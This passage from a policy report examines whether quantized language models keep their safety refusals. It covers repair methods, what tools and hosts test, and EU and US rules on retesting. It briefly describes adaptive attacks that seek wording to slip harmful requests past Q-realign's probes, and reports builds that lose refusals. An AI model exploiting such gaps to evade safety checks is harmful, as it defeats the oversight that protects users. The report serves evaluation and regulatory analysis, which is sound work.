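The premise is also uncertain, since Le found the opposite and Chen and colleagues' results clearly support it only for small amounts of harmful data. An older remedy, Safe LoRA, may be enough in some cases. It projects an adapter onto directions derived from the difference between a chat model and its base model. In Le's experiment with Llama-2-7B-Chat and partly harmful training data, Safe LoRA reduced the attack success rate to 0.19 percent for both the full-precision model and the GPTQ-quantized model.

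Safe LoRA did much worse in Tan and colleagues' tests. With a similar share of harmful data and the same full-precision model, it reduced harmful replies only from 44.2 to 34.0 percent. The two teams used different tasks and possibly different settings. Since results can differ this much, one team's result guarantees little about a repair method, and only one team has reported results for ExSQF so far.

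### What each method requires

The table compares the methods. The ExSQF column assumes that its safety matrix resembles Safe LoRA's.

| | Critical weight protection | Q-realign | ExSQF |
|---|---|---|---|
| When it acts | While compressing a finished model | While compressing a fine-tuned model | Before and after fine-tuning a compressed model |
| Models needed | Full-precision model | Fine-tuned model and its safety-trained original | Full-precision chat model and its base |
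| Safety data | 128 harmful requests, plus stereotype pairs | 150 harmful requests, plus 500 for the probes | None beyond the two models |
| Gradients | For all weights | For quantization settings, one layer at a time | For the adapter |
| Running the result | Software that mixes 4-bit and 16-bit weights | Software for 8-bit weights and activations | Compressed model with an adapter |

Someone who has only a downloaded 4-bit file also needs a full-precision model to use any of these methods. The methods suit different users, so a rule requiring any one of them would not fit everyone who compresses a model. If a company trains an adapter on a build after it passes a safety test, the test result no longer covers the model its customers use.

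No outside team appears to have tested any of the three methods. Al Hakim and colleagues used models with roughly 7 to 8 billion weights. Tan and colleagues used models with up to 9 billion. They say Q-realign can process a 30-billion-weight model on one consumer graphics card, but they report no safety results at that size.

There is also no sign of a test against adaptive attacks, in which the attacker knows the defence and searches for prompts that get around it. Al Hakim and colleagues list this gap as a limitation of their study. An attacker who knew about Q-realign could look for wording that puts a harmful request on the harmless side of the probes' boundaries. Tan and colleagues measured safety only with standard AdvBench requests, which are not designed to do this.

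## What quantization tools and model hosts check today

Toolmakers, developers and hosts already test compressed models, sometimes at considerable expense. They mostly check whether a compressed model predicts text, solves problems and uses other software as well as the original.

None of the main quantization tools seems to run a safety test by default. The clearest exception among developers is OpenAI, which published refusal results for gpt-oss, two open models it releases at roughly 4 bits per weight.

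### Checks in the main tools

LLM Compressor is a quantization tool from the vLLM project. vLLM's guide to quantizing models to 4-bit weights and 8-bit activations includes an optional accuracy check after compression, using 250 questions from the GSM8K mathematics benchmark. For a model that answers about 77 percent correctly, a score from 250 questions is uncertain by about 5 percentage points either way. A Red Hat Developer lesson on the same tool also has students compare the compressed model's accuracy with the original's. Fayyaz's promise of the "same accuracy" from an 8-bit Llama refers to this kind of score.

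NVIDIA's equivalent tool is Model Optimizer. Its instructions, *Evaluation scripts for LLM tasks*, cover third-party accuracy benchmarks and recommend a separate NVIDIA program, NeMo Evaluator, for a wider choice of benchmarks. Users could presumably add a safety benchmark, but they would have to think of doing so themselves.

NVIDIA's tutorial *Fine-Tuning gpt-oss for Accuracy and Performance with Quantization Aware Training* measures refusals, but only unwanted ones. The smaller gpt-oss model's pass rate on a false-refusal test rose from 30 percent to 98 percent. A model that refuses nothing could also pass such a test, so anyone following the recipe would need to test harmful requests too.

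llama.cpp's perplexity tool can also compare a GGUF build's predictions with the original model's, and llama.cpp's developers rank their builds of Llama 3 8B by this comparison. Qwen recommends that people who make their own builds run the perplexity check on a test file of Wikipedia text, but warns that this is a poor test for chat models.

People who publish GGUF builds use the same measures. In *Comparing sub 50GB Llama 4 Scout quants (KLD/Top P)*, one publisher compared several small builds of Meta's Llama 4 Scout and prominently warned that each measure is incomplete. localbench's *GGUF Quantization Quality Benchmark* is closer to ordinary use because it formats its test samples as chats. But it scores the tokens of the prompt rather than the model's reply, so it does not directly test whether the reply opens with a refusal. It also uses the chat template from the official release, so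 it would miss a faulty template inside the GGUF file.

### Perplexity, divergence and flips

To calculate perplexity, the tool records the probability the model gave to each actual next token, averages the negative logarithms, and takes the exponential. If the probabilities are 0.5, 0.25 and 0.125, the perplexity is 4, as if the model were choosing among four equally likely tokens each time. A build that gave 0.25, 0.5 and 0.125 would also score 4, although two of its three predictions had changed.

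KL divergence, which CAQ uses in its loss, would detect this change because it compares the two models' probabilities at each position. The tool then averages it over the text. But a larger divergence doesn't always mean a different reply. Suppose the original gives "I" (as in "I cannot") a probability of 0.52 and "Sure" 0.48, and the build reverses them. The divergence is only 0.003, but the most likely opening has changed. If "I" instead falls from 0.90 to 0.70 and "Sure" rises from 0.10 to 0.30, the divergence is 0.116, about 36 times as large, but "I" is still the most likely opening.

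Besides perplexity, the llama.cpp tool reports how often the original and quantized models have the same most likely token. In a sample output from the tool's guide, *llama perplexity*, quantization raised perplexity by only 2.8 percent, but the two models disagreed about the most likely token at 8.1 percent of positions.

*Accuracy is Not All You Need* (2024) applies the same idea to whole answers. A flip is an answer that changes from right to wrong or from wrong to right after compression. Suppose a model and its build each answer 100 questions:

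| | Build right | Build wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Original right | 62 | 8 |
| Original wrong | 8 | 22 |

The original and quantized models both score 70 percent, so an accuracy check shows no change, but 16 answers have switched between right and wrong. The count excludes answers that both models got wrong, even if the wording changed, because two models rarely produce identical free text.

Flips tend to rise with KL divergence, but divergence on ordinary text may not be a reliable way for a publisher to estimate how many refusals would change. *How Divergence Becomes Decision Flips in Compressed Language Models* (2026) examines 802 compressed or otherwise altered versions of models and finds that the relationship between divergence and changed tokens depends on the text. On mathematics problems, a few tokens accounted for most of the divergence, so the same average divergence meant fewer changed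 tokens than on natural text. The relationship may be different again for refusals, and a publisher would have to test harmful requests to find out.

### Developers who test the precision they ship

A developer can avoid the gap between the tested model and the compressed one by releasing the model at the precision it tested. OpenAI did this with gpt-oss. According to OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), post-training, including safety training, already used 4-bit weights in the parts of the model that contain over 90 percent of its parameters.

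The format is MXFP4, in which blocks of 32 weights share an 8-bit scale, for an average of 4.25 bits per weight. Weights not stored in this format take more space, so dividing the published file sizes by the number of weights gives about 4.5 bits per weight for the larger model and 5.3 for the smaller one.

OpenAI states on the Hugging Face page for *gpt-oss-120b* that it ran all its evaluations with this same quantization. That presumably includes the safety results in the model card. The model avoided unsafe output in 97.9 to 99.3 percent of jailbreak tests, depending on the category. On a harder set of realistic conversations, it did so for 69.2 percent of nonviolent illicit requests. These numbers are not especially reassuring, but they describe the file that people download.

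OpenAI's results do not show how much quantization reduced safety, because they do not include a 16-bit version. A safety-retention test would have to treat the 4-bit file as the original. Anyone who compresses that file further, or fine-tunes it and then rounds it again as in NVIDIA's tutorial, makes a new build that OpenAI's results do not cover. OpenAI argues that tests of open models should reflect the ways other people can modify them, and it tested versions it had deliberately fine-tuned to be dangerous. Further compression is less drastic than such fine-tuning but much more common.

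Moonshot AI, the Chinese company that develops the Kimi models, also trains and tests at low precision. It used quantization-aware training for Kimi K2 Thinking, a model with a trillion weights, and rounded most of them to 4-bit integers. In its announcement, the company reports that this roughly doubled generation speed and that all the benchmark results come from the 4-bit model.

The Hugging Face page for Moonshot AI's Kimi K2 Thinking reports benchmarks for reasoning, general knowledge, writing, health questions, web search and coding. The model was tested at the precision it ships in, which makes these capability scores more trustworthy. But the page reports no refusal or jailbreak results, so it gives users no safety result to rely on at any precision.

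The same page explains how to unpack the 4-bit weights into a 16-bit format. The unpacked file is much larger, but it contains the same rounded values, so a rule that exempted 16-bit files would exempt a 4-bit model saved this way.

Releasing a model in low precision does not stop other people from compressing it again. Moonshot's newer Kimi K3 ships in MXFP4, and *Kimi K3 W4AFP8* is a third-party conversion to a different 4-bit format with 8-bit activations. Its publisher reports scores within two standard errors of the official ones on four benchmarks. That standard is easier to meet with a small test, because small tests have larger standard errors. A "no significant difference" rule for refusals has the same problem.

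Outsiders can inspect an open-weight model's file and repeat the tests. If a closed model's developer reports the tested precision in a system card, outsiders have to trust that report and the developer's assurance that it still serves the same version.

### Testing a host from the outside

Users of a hosted model have the same difficulty even if the weights are public, because they see only the replies. In *Model Equality Testing*, Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024) showed that users can still detect many changes. Their test compares replies from a host with replies from the published weights to check whether both sets could have come from the same model.

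A user sends the same 20 to 25 prompts to both versions, with random sampling switched on, and collects about ten replies per prompt from each. The test then counts how often two replies to a prompt have the same character in the same position. The estimated distance between the versions is

distance = A + B − 2C

where A is the average match between two replies from the published weights, B is the average match between two replies from the host, and C is the average match between one reply from each. If A is 0.30, B is 0.34 and C is 0.27, the distance is 0.10. If the versions were identical, all three averages would be about equal and the distance would be close to zero.

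Random sampling produces some distance even between identical models. To allow for this, the user can pool the two sets of replies, split them at random many times and recalculate the distance each time. If fewer than 1 percent of the random splits give a distance as large as the original, the test flags the host.

In the summer of 2024, Gao and colleagues tested 31 endpoints (a particular model at a particular host) from nine companies, all serving Meta's Llama models. They flagged an endpoint only if it differed from both the 32-bit and 16-bit versions of the published weights, so 16-bit serving would not count against it. They flagged eleven endpoints, including all four from the search company Perplexity. An audit with one set of prompts cost less than a dollar.

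Only two of the nine companies had disclosed any change that could affect the replies. One, Together AI, had disclosed quantization but passed every test, so either it hadn't quantized those endpoints or the test missed the effect. The paper discloses that Liang is a co-founder of Together AI.

The test does not show what caused a difference. Perplexity's version of Llama-3 8B was about as far from the published weights as OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo was, but its replies varied less than they should have. A different sampling setting could reduce that variation without any change to the weights.

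A difference in replies does not necessarily mean a model is less safe. In simulations, an equality test could usually detect 8-bit compression, which barely moved overall refusal rates in Kaya's experiments. A host that had to pass such a test would have trouble offering any compressed model, however safe. The equality test would work better as a trigger for repeating the safety test when a host's replies no longer match those of the build that passed it.

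Later researchers have extended the equality test to harmful prompts. *Real Money, Fake Models* (2026) investigates "shadow APIs", unofficial services that claim to resell access to well-known models. The test covered three of these services and included prompts from AdvBench and JailbreakBench as well as mathematics and science questions. It flagged one service's supposed GPT-5 on both the mathematics and science questions. The paper warns that passing does not certify a service, because the test covers only the prompts the tester sampled. The sample therefore needs to include harmful prompts.

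### Moonshot's vendor verifier

Moonshot AI has a commercial reason to care how other companies run its models, since poor hosting makes the models look bad. It also competes with those hosts by selling access itself. In *K2-Vendor-Verifier Now Includes "Kimi K2 Thinking"* (2025), the company complains that the model's performance varies between hosts and that users have no easy way to check.

The verifier mainly tests tool calls, in which a model uses other software, for example to search the web. It sends the host a fixed set of conversations and compares the results with those from Moonshot's own service. EvalScope's *K2-Vendor-Verifier*, a version for a general testing program, describes two main measures. Trigger similarity measures whether the host's model calls a tool in the same conversations as Moonshot's does, and schema accuracy is the share of calls in the correct format.

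Trigger similarity is an F1 score, calculated as 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall). Precision is the share of the host's calls that Moonshot's service also made, and recall is the share of Moonshot's calls that the host also made. A host should score at least about 0.73. The minimum is well below 1 presumably because random sampling can make two runs of the same model differ.

vLLM's *Chasing 100% Accuracy* describes what happened when an engineer ran the test on an earlier Kimi K2 model in vLLM. The table compares the results with those from Moonshot's service on about 4,000 requests.

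| Version | Tool calls | Valid | Invalid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moonshot's service | 1,286 | 1,286 | 0 |
| vLLM, first attempt | 248 | 218 | 30 |
| vLLM, after repairs | 1,325 | 1,007 | 318 |

After the repairs, precision was 82.0 percent and recall was 85.2 percent, for an F1 score of 0.836. That is well above 0.73, but 24 percent of the calls were still invalid. The second measure is necessary because a host could pass on the main measure and still frustrate its users.

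Moonshot has since greatly expanded the verifier. *Rebuilding the "Chain of Trust"*, which accompanied its Kimi K2.6 model, lists six checks covering sampling settings, reading text in images, reasoning about images, competition mathematics, tool calls and software engineering. None of them measures refusals. Moonshot chose the mathematics test partly because its long answers expose damage from quantization that shorter tests miss. The company also gives hosts early access to new models so that they can run the checks before release, and it plans a public leaderboard of the results.

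### Why the same weights behave differently

The vLLM engineer had not compressed the model any further or changed its weights. Most of the failures came from the chat template. A prompt should end with a marker that opens the assistant's turn, but vLLM left it out. For security, vLLM passes a template only the options that the template explicitly declares, and Kimi's template had not declared the option that adds this marker. Without the marker, the model often continued the conversation as plain text instead of calling a tool.

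The second fault affected conversations in which an earlier message had no text. vLLM converted the empty message into a list, and the template then printed the list's code into the prompt. The third fault was in how vLLM read tool calls. It discarded any call that the model named in a slightly unusual way, even if the rest of the call was correct.

Some of the difference remained because Moonshot's service renames old tool calls to match the format the model expects, and its Enforcer component stops the model from calling tools that the user hasn't offered. vLLM had no such component, which explains many of the 318 invalid calls that were left after the repairs.

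These faults affected tool calls, but a missing marker could plausibly affect refusals too, because it changes how the model's reply begins. This makes the template a more credible explanation for the large refusal losses in Kadadekar's audit, where the originals and the most damaged builds ran in different software. Sampling settings are another possible cause. Kimi found that they accounted for a significant share of the odd benchmark scores users reported, and responded by fixing temperature at 1.0 and top-p at 0.95 when the model reasons before answering.

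Even correctly configured software can produce small differences. Computers round the result of each addition, so the order of the additions can change the total. With three significant digits, 100 + 0.4 rounds to 100, and adding another 0.4 still gives 100. Adding the two small numbers first gives 0.8, and 100 + 0.8 rounds to 101. Serving programs may add numbers in a different order when they process more requests at once, which can occasionally change which token gets the highest score.

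A tester should therefore measure how many answers change when only the software, the batch of requests or the session changes. According to *Sirius-Tiamat* (2026), Blagojevich and Sunderland did this for two decision models and counted only the changes beyond that number as effects of quantization. The same control would suit a safety-retention test. If restarting the server changes 3 percent of the labels and quantization changes 4 percent, most of that 4 percent is weak evidence of an effect from quantization.

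### Adding refusals to the existing tests

Moonshot's verifier already has most of what a safety-retention test needs, including fixed prompts, reference results, a pass mark and a procedure that hosts can run themselves. Testing refusals would also require harmful and harmless prompts, a judge model and a limit on how much safety a model may lose.

Adding a refusal test would probably take little extra computing. The six checks take about 15 hours on two servers with eight graphics processors each, or 240 processor-hours. The mathematics test uses 32 attempts at each problem and allows up to 98,304 tokens per attempt. A refusal test with 500 prompts would involve fewer replies, and most would be far shorter.

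Choosing the reference would be harder. If Moonshot used its own service as the reference, the results might reflect safeguards that are not in the published weights, just as its tool-call results reflect the Enforcer. A host could then fail because it lacked a filter, even if its build refused as often as the original weights did. OpenAI similarly warns that developers using gpt-oss may need to add safeguards to match the protection in its own products. The test's designers would have to specify whether the test compares two sets of weights or two complete services.

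Customers also put less pressure on hosts to run such a test, because someone who asks for harmful instructions and gets them has no reason to complain. Users do notice when a failed tool call breaks their software, and Moonshot built its verifier after users complained about poor benchmark scores.

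## What EU and US law require when a tested model is compressed

If customers put little pressure on hosts to test refusals, the law could require them to. Neither the EU's AI Act nor the frontier-model laws of California and New York expressly requires such a test.

Suppose a developer tests the safety of its chat model at 16 bits, and then either the developer or an unrelated person who has downloaded the weights publishes a 4-bit build. If the model is among the most advanced, EU rules probably require the developer to take its own build into account, though perhaps not to test it. California and New York largely let the developer decide whether the build counts as a modified model. The unrelated person almost certainly has no duty under any of these laws. Developers of smaller models have few duties whoever makes the build, and nearly all the models in the compression studies are in this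 group.

### Which models the EU rules cover

The AI Act has applied to general-purpose AI models since August 2025. Its duties fall on the provider, usually the company that develops a model and puts it on the EU market under its own name. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) explain how the Commission interprets the Act. The Commission bases its enforcement on them, but they do not bind the courts.

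Under the guidelines, a model that generates language normally counts as general-purpose if its training took more than 10²³ operations. Above 10²⁵ operations, the Act presumes that the model poses systemic risk, a category for the most advanced models. For most language models, the guidelines estimate training compute as

C ≈ 6 × P × D

where P is the number of weights and D is the number of training tokens. Meta trained Llama-3.1-8B on about 15 trillion tokens, which gives 7.2 × 10²³ operations. That makes it a general-purpose model, but about 14 times below the threshold for systemic risk. The largest Llama 3.1 model, with 405 billion weights, comes to about 3.6 × 10²⁵ and exceeds it.

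Only providers of models with systemic risk have to evaluate and reduce that risk. Other providers must document their model, including how they tested it and what they found, and give information to companies that build on it. Neither duty applies to a model under a free and open-source licence unless it poses systemic risk. A developer can therefore release an open 8-billion-weight model without documenting a safety test at any precision.

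### When the developer releases the build

The Commission's guidelines mention quantization once, in section 2.2, where they list it with distillation and the merging of weights among the techniques that make it hard to say where one model ends and another begins. The Commission therefore treats everything the developer does after the start of pre-training as part of the same model's lifecycle, so the developer's own 4-bit build is not a new model.

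This means the developer does not have to notify the Commission again, but its existing duties extend to the build. The developer must keep any required documentation up to date. If the model poses systemic risk, the developer must also keep assessing and reducing that risk throughout the model's lifecycle. The guidelines do not state whether assessing the model at 16 bits is enough for a 4-bit build.

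A voluntary code of practice gives more detail on these assessments. Its Safety and Security chapter is relevant only to models with systemic risk, according to the European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*. The signatories include Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI, while xAI signed only that chapter. The Commission's list does not include Meta, Alibaba or Moonshot AI, which develop many of the open models that people quantize. Companies that don't sign must show in another way that they meet the same legal duties.

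The *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues) defines a model broadly enough to include a quantized build, although the chapter does not mention quantization. A model can have many versions, and a risk assessment has to cover all those that together create the risk, including the widely used ones. If most customers use the 4-bit build, the developer would probably have to include it. This is an inference, because the examples in the definition are versions with different fine-tuning, tools or safeguards.

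Before release, the developer prepares a Model Report for the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models. The report describes each version the developer will release, explains how the versions differ in risk and safeguards, and compares their test scores. The tests need external validity, meaning that their results must be a reasonable guide to how the model behaves outside the test. Developers can show this by documenting how the test conditions differ from real use, for example that the model was tested at 16 bits but is served at 4. The chapter therefore comes close to requiring a test of the 4-bit version if it is part of the launch.

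The requirement is weaker if the developer adds the build later. The developer must update the report at least every six months if the model is among its most capable on the market, with exceptions such as when the model's capabilities and propensities have not changed. By then, people may have been using the build for months. Outside that schedule, the developer must update the report only if it has reasonable grounds to believe that something has materially undermined its case for the model's safety. One example in the chapter is a material change in the model's capabilities or propensities, which further post-training could cause. When a deliberate change triggers an update, the developer must complete a full risk assessment before releasing the change, but it can reuse the parts of its earlier assessment that still apply.

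A developer who hasn't tested the compressed model may have no grounds to believe that anything has changed. Published research on quantization might provide those grounds, but most of it covers small models, and many of the losses it reports are a few points, which a developer could call immaterial.

The chapter also lists only four systemic risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control over a model; large-scale cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. Developers have to look for others too, but a model giving more help with ordinary crime would probably not count as one. Many AdvBench requests are for that kind of help, so a 10-point fall in AdvBench refusals would not necessarily require a new report.

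Signatories also commit to running lighter evaluations at trigger points they choose, such as a stage of development. A developer could make quantization a trigger point and run a safety-retention test there, but the chapter does not require this.

### "Similarly safe" builds

The chapter relaxes some duties for a model that is "similarly safe or safer" than one the developer has already assessed. For example, the developer can skip the independent external evaluation. The comparison is between single versions, so a developer might claim that its 4-bit build qualifies, with the 16-bit original as the reference.

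Samwald and colleagues set three conditions:

- The developer foresees no materially different way for the build to cause the harm.
- The build scores no higher than the reference on relevant lightweight benchmarks, apart from a negligible margin or minor gains that add no material risk.
- The developer knows of no difference, including in safeguards, that could foreseeably increase the risk by a material amount.

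The benchmark condition works badly for compression, though it works well for models that are safer because they are less capable. Suppose the original model scores 60 on a test of virology knowledge and refuses 95 percent of requests for help with biological weapons, while the compressed build scores 59 and refuses 75 percent. The build meets the benchmark condition because its score is slightly lower, unless the developer also chose a benchmark that measures harmful compliance. It should fail the condition about known differences, but only if someone has measured its refusals.

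Developers must also allow a safety margin for uncertainty. The AI Office could argue that a developer who never tested the build's refusals cannot have left a wide enough margin, but the chapter leaves this open.

### When someone else publishes the build

A person unrelated to the original provider who changes a model is a downstream modifier. Under section 3.2 of the guidelines, a modifier becomes a provider only if the modification significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. The indicator of a significant change is whether the modification used more than a third of the original model's training compute. Orrick's *Guidelines on the Scope of the Obligation for GPAI Models* (2025) notes that this threshold applies only to downstream actors, not to the original provider.

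If the modifier cannot find out or estimate the original compute, the guidelines substitute a third of 10²³ operations, or a third of 10²⁵ for a model with systemic risk. Post-training quantization does not come near even the lower figure. Suppose someone calibrates an 8-billion-weight model on 128 passages of 2,048 tokens, or 262,144 tokens in all. Running one token through the model takes about two operations per weight, a multiplication and an addition, so calibration takes

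2 × (8 × 10⁹) × 262,144 ≈ 4.2 × 10¹⁵ operations

A third of 10²³ is 3.3 × 10²², about eight million times the calibration compute. A modifier could estimate the original compute for Llama-3.1-8B, so the threshold would be a third of 7.2 × 10²³, about 57 million times the calibration compute.

Some methods need more computation than this. The table uses the guidelines' formula, 6 × P × D, for training. Entries in hours assume one graphics processor working at its full capacity of 300 trillion operations per second, a speed used in one of the guidelines' examples.

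| Modification | Operations | How many times smaller than a third of 10²³ |
|---|---|---|
| Calibrating an 8-billion-weight model | 4.2 × 10¹⁵ | 8 million |
| Repairing a build with Q-resafe, 1.2 hours | 1.3 × 10¹⁸ | 26,000 |
| Compressing a 175-billion-weight model with GPTQ, 4 hours | 4.3 × 10¹⁸ | 7,700 |
| Quantization-aware training of an 8-billion-weight model on 1 billion tokens | 4.8 × 10¹⁹ | 700 |

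Someone would have to train Llama-3.1-8B on about 700 billion tokens to reach a third of 10²³ operations, or about 5 trillion tokens to reach a third of the model's original training compute. Training at low precision doesn't change these figures, because the guidelines count every operation equally.

The Commission chose a relative threshold because modifications typically involve training a model on more data, which takes more compute for a larger model. Quantization can change every weight without further training, so the compute it uses is a poor guide to how much the model's behaviour has changed.

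### Could lost refusals be a "significant change"?

The compute threshold is only an indicator, and the guidelines call for case-by-case assessment. In principle, a modification that uses little compute could still cause a significant change. The European Commission's *General FAQ* leaves less room for such cases, since it says modifiers become providers in exceptional circumstances, "specifically" when they use more than a third of the original compute. Neither text is binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can give an authoritative interpretation.

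A loss of refusals fits the standard poorly, even on the more flexible reading. The Act ties systemic risk to the capabilities of the most advanced models, so compressing a small model would not normally affect that risk. Nor is losing refusals obviously a change in generality or capabilities, because the original model already had the knowledge and refused to share it.

The argument that quantization is a significant change is stronger when a model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations starts helping with cyberattacks in its 4-bit build. But then someone who quantized the model with a single command would have to notify the Commission and assess systemic risk, which would be hard to reconcile with the Commission's stated aim of sparing people who make minor changes. No official text applies the standard to a quantized build, so all of this is inference.

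The Act covers models supplied in the course of a commercial activity, so someone who shares builds as a hobby may fall outside it anyway. A repository does not become the provider of the models it stores, and in the guidelines' example the provider is the developer who uploaded the model. A company that serves a 4-bit build to paying customers is clearly engaged in commercial activity, but if it only quantized the model, it too would be far below the compute threshold.

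The Commission makes large-scale modifiers responsible for systemic risk partly because the original developer cannot reasonably foresee the effects of such changes. By the same reasoning, a developer that publishes open weights should consider quantization in its risk assessment, because it can foresee that people will quantize the model. The code of practice supports this reading. Under the code, safeguards should suit the way the developer releases the model, and the examples of monitoring after release include watching software repositories. But these provisions concern only models with systemic risk, and none of them expressly requires a developer to test builds that other people make.

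### High-risk systems

The AI Act has separate rules for AI systems, meaning finished products such as a tool that ranks job applicants. High-risk systems must meet requirements such as accuracy, robustness and data quality. A change to one of these systems is a substantial modification, however much compute it uses, if the provider did not plan for it in the original assessment and it affects whether the system meets the requirements, or if it changes the system's intended purpose. The system then needs a new assessment, and if another company made the change, that company takes over the provider's duties.

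Suppose an employer buys a recruitment tool that runs a 16-bit model, then swaps in a 4-bit build to save money. If the new build ranks applicants less accurately, the tool may no longer meet the requirements, and the employer could become its provider. If the supplier had planned for and assessed the 4-bit build from the start, the swap would not be a substantial modification. For a tool like this, accuracy and bias matter more than refusals.

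These rules do not apply yet. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), an amending law, postponed them until 2 December 2027 for high-risk uses such as employment and education, and until 2 August 2028 for safety components of regulated products (Mayer Brown, *EU AI Act News*, 2026).

According to The Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026), a system already on the market by the relevant date generally falls under the rules only if its design changes significantly afterwards. If the employer bought the tool in 2026 and switched to the 4-bit build in 2028, the switch might therefore bring the whole system under the Act, depending on whether compression counts as a significant design change. The Act has no specific rule on this.

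### The Commission's powers since August 2026

The Commission has been able to enforce the duties on general-purpose models since 2 August 2026. It can request information from providers, evaluate their models, require providers to reduce risks and have a model recalled from the market. *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026) also lists the power to restrict access to a model.

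The maximum fine is 3 percent of a company's worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. A company with a turnover of €20 billion could therefore be fined up to €600 million. Providers have until August 2027 to bring into compliance any models released before August 2025, including the whole Llama 3.1 family.

The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August 2026, according to *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* (Mätzler). *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reported that by late November the Commission had questioned OpenAI and Anthropic about safety incidents. The AI Office could use the same power to ask a provider what precision it tested its model at and what precision it serves. It would have to choose its questions carefully, because its evaluation unit had only 36 staff in July, according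 to *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026).

### California and New York

In the United States, the closest equivalents are state laws. California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, took effect in January 2026. It covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, ten times the EU's threshold for systemic risk. Llama-3.1-8B was trained with about 1/140 of that number, and even the 405-billion-weight version is below the threshold.

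A developer of a model above the threshold must publish a transparency report before or when it deploys a new model or a "substantially modified version" of an existing one. A developer with annual revenue of more than $500 million must also summarize its assessment of catastrophic risks in the report. These are risks of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, from a single incident involving, for example, a biological weapon or a cyberattack.

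SB 53 does not define "substantially modified", and it neither includes nor excludes quantization. Each large developer must publish a safety framework that includes how it decides when a modification is substantial enough to require a new report. A developer could treat every new precision as a substantial modification, set a limit on how many refusals a model can lose before a new report is required, or leave compression out of its framework.

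There are reasonable arguments for and against treating a quantized build as substantially modified. Quantization can change every weight, and a build that no longer refused requests about biological weapons would pose a different risk from the model described in the published report. But the law's rule for counting compute gives fine-tuning and reinforcement learning as examples of material modifications, and quantization usually involves neither. It would also be odd to call the build substantially modified if its refusals and capabilities barely changed.

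Two other parts of SB 53 could matter more in practice. The law prohibits materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, so a developer that presented 16-bit results as if they described its 4-bit service might break it. The law also penalizes large developers that fail to follow their own frameworks. If a large developer promised in its framework to retest compressed builds and didn't, California's attorney general could seek up to $1 million per violation. Applying either provision to quantization is again an inference.

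SB 53 does not apply to someone unrelated to the original developer who publishes a compressed version of a model. The law defines a frontier developer as someone who has trained, or begun to train, a frontier model and has used, or intends to use, enough computing in that training to meet the law's threshold. Someone who downloads the weights and uses 10¹⁵ or even 10¹⁹ operations to compress them does not meet this definition.

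New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. The version the legislature passed in 2025 covered some models distilled from a frontier model, if the computing cost more than $5 million. This provision would not have covered ordinary quantization, which is not distillation and costs far less.

Amendments in 2026 made New York's act similar to SB 53, and it now also requires developers to report before deploying a substantially modified model. Like SB 53, it appears to leave "substantially modified" undefined. A developer covered by both laws would probably use the same definition in each state, and an unrelated person who compresses the model would again fall outside the rules.

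### Audits and voluntary commitments

Illinois's SB 315 provides for independent audits of large frontier developers from 2028. An outside auditor might notice that a company tests a model at one precision and sells it at another. But an audit that checks only whether the company follows its own safety framework would cover compressed builds only where the framework does.

Two California bills from 2025 concerned who checks AI models. An early version of SB 813 would have let private organizations certify models and given developers of certified models a defence in some lawsuits. This would have raised the question of whether a certificate for a 16-bit model also protected a developer whose 4-bit build caused harm. AB 1405, as introduced, would have set up a state system for enrolling AI auditors and reporting their misconduct, but it did not address which version of a model they must test.

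At the federal level, President Trump and six companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI) signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence in September 2026. According to the Associated Press report *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*, the accord covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. It is voluntary, and nobody can enforce it in court. A signatory could ask its auditor to examine compressed builds, but the accord does not apply to anyone else who publishes one.

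## The proposal to require retesting, written out as a rule

None of these laws clearly requires anyone to retest a model after compressing it, and Ferrara's August 2026 article proposes that they should. Ferrara wants evaluators to check quantized builds for stereotypes in open-ended answers as well as for refusals, and to record the precision and configuration they tested. He also wants any test suite that serves as a kind of certification to include long open-ended answers in more than one language. He opposes requiring a particular fix, because one fix, letting the model reason before answering, roughly halved the stereotypes in one model family and had no effect in another.

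The article leaves open who must test, how much worse a build may be than its original, and what happens if it fails. How much work the rule requires depends mostly on these choices. For a small model, testing seven builds in English with a 5-point limit would take less than a day on one machine. Testing with a 2-point limit on refusals in eight languages could take a month on the same machine.

The recorded precision should be the measured average bits per weight, not the label. The measurements in *QuantiBias* show that labels overstate compression by 11 to 40 percent. The article incorrectly states that labels understate it by a factor of 3 to 14. Two of Ferrara's builds, both labeled 2-bit, averaged 2.22 and 2.79 bits per weight.

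### Filling in the blanks

A retesting rule might require a publisher to run a safety-retention test before releasing a build. The table gives one way to fill in the details.

| Blank | Possible entry |
|---|---|
| Artifact | The exact file, in a named runtime, with its chat template and sampling settings |
| Behaviours | Refusal of plain harmful requests and of jailbreaks, refusal of harmless requests, stereotypes in open answers |
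| Languages | Every language in which the publisher advertises the model |
| Permitted loss | 5 points for each behaviour in each language |
| On failure | No release until a corrected build passes, and publication of the failed result |

A fingerprint of the file would not fully identify what the publisher tested. *QuantiBias* points out that the same file can run at different precision, depending on which routine the server uses to multiply numbers. Ferrara therefore recorded the routine for every run, and a rule could require the same.

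The choice of behaviours matters because, as Ferrara argues, developers who must pass an unspecified "safety evaluation" will reasonably choose the standard short tests. The rule should also specify the form of the questions. In *Safety Under Scaffolding*, Gringras (2026) gave leading models the same questions in multiple-choice and open-ended form, and the measured scores on several benchmarks changed by about 5 to 20 points. Since most people write freely to chat models, the test should use open-ended prompts.

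Each behaviour also needs its own limit. If the rule averaged scores across behaviours, a build that lost refusals could still pass by becoming less biased. Gringras found that a combined safety score was too unreliable to support a decision about releasing a model.

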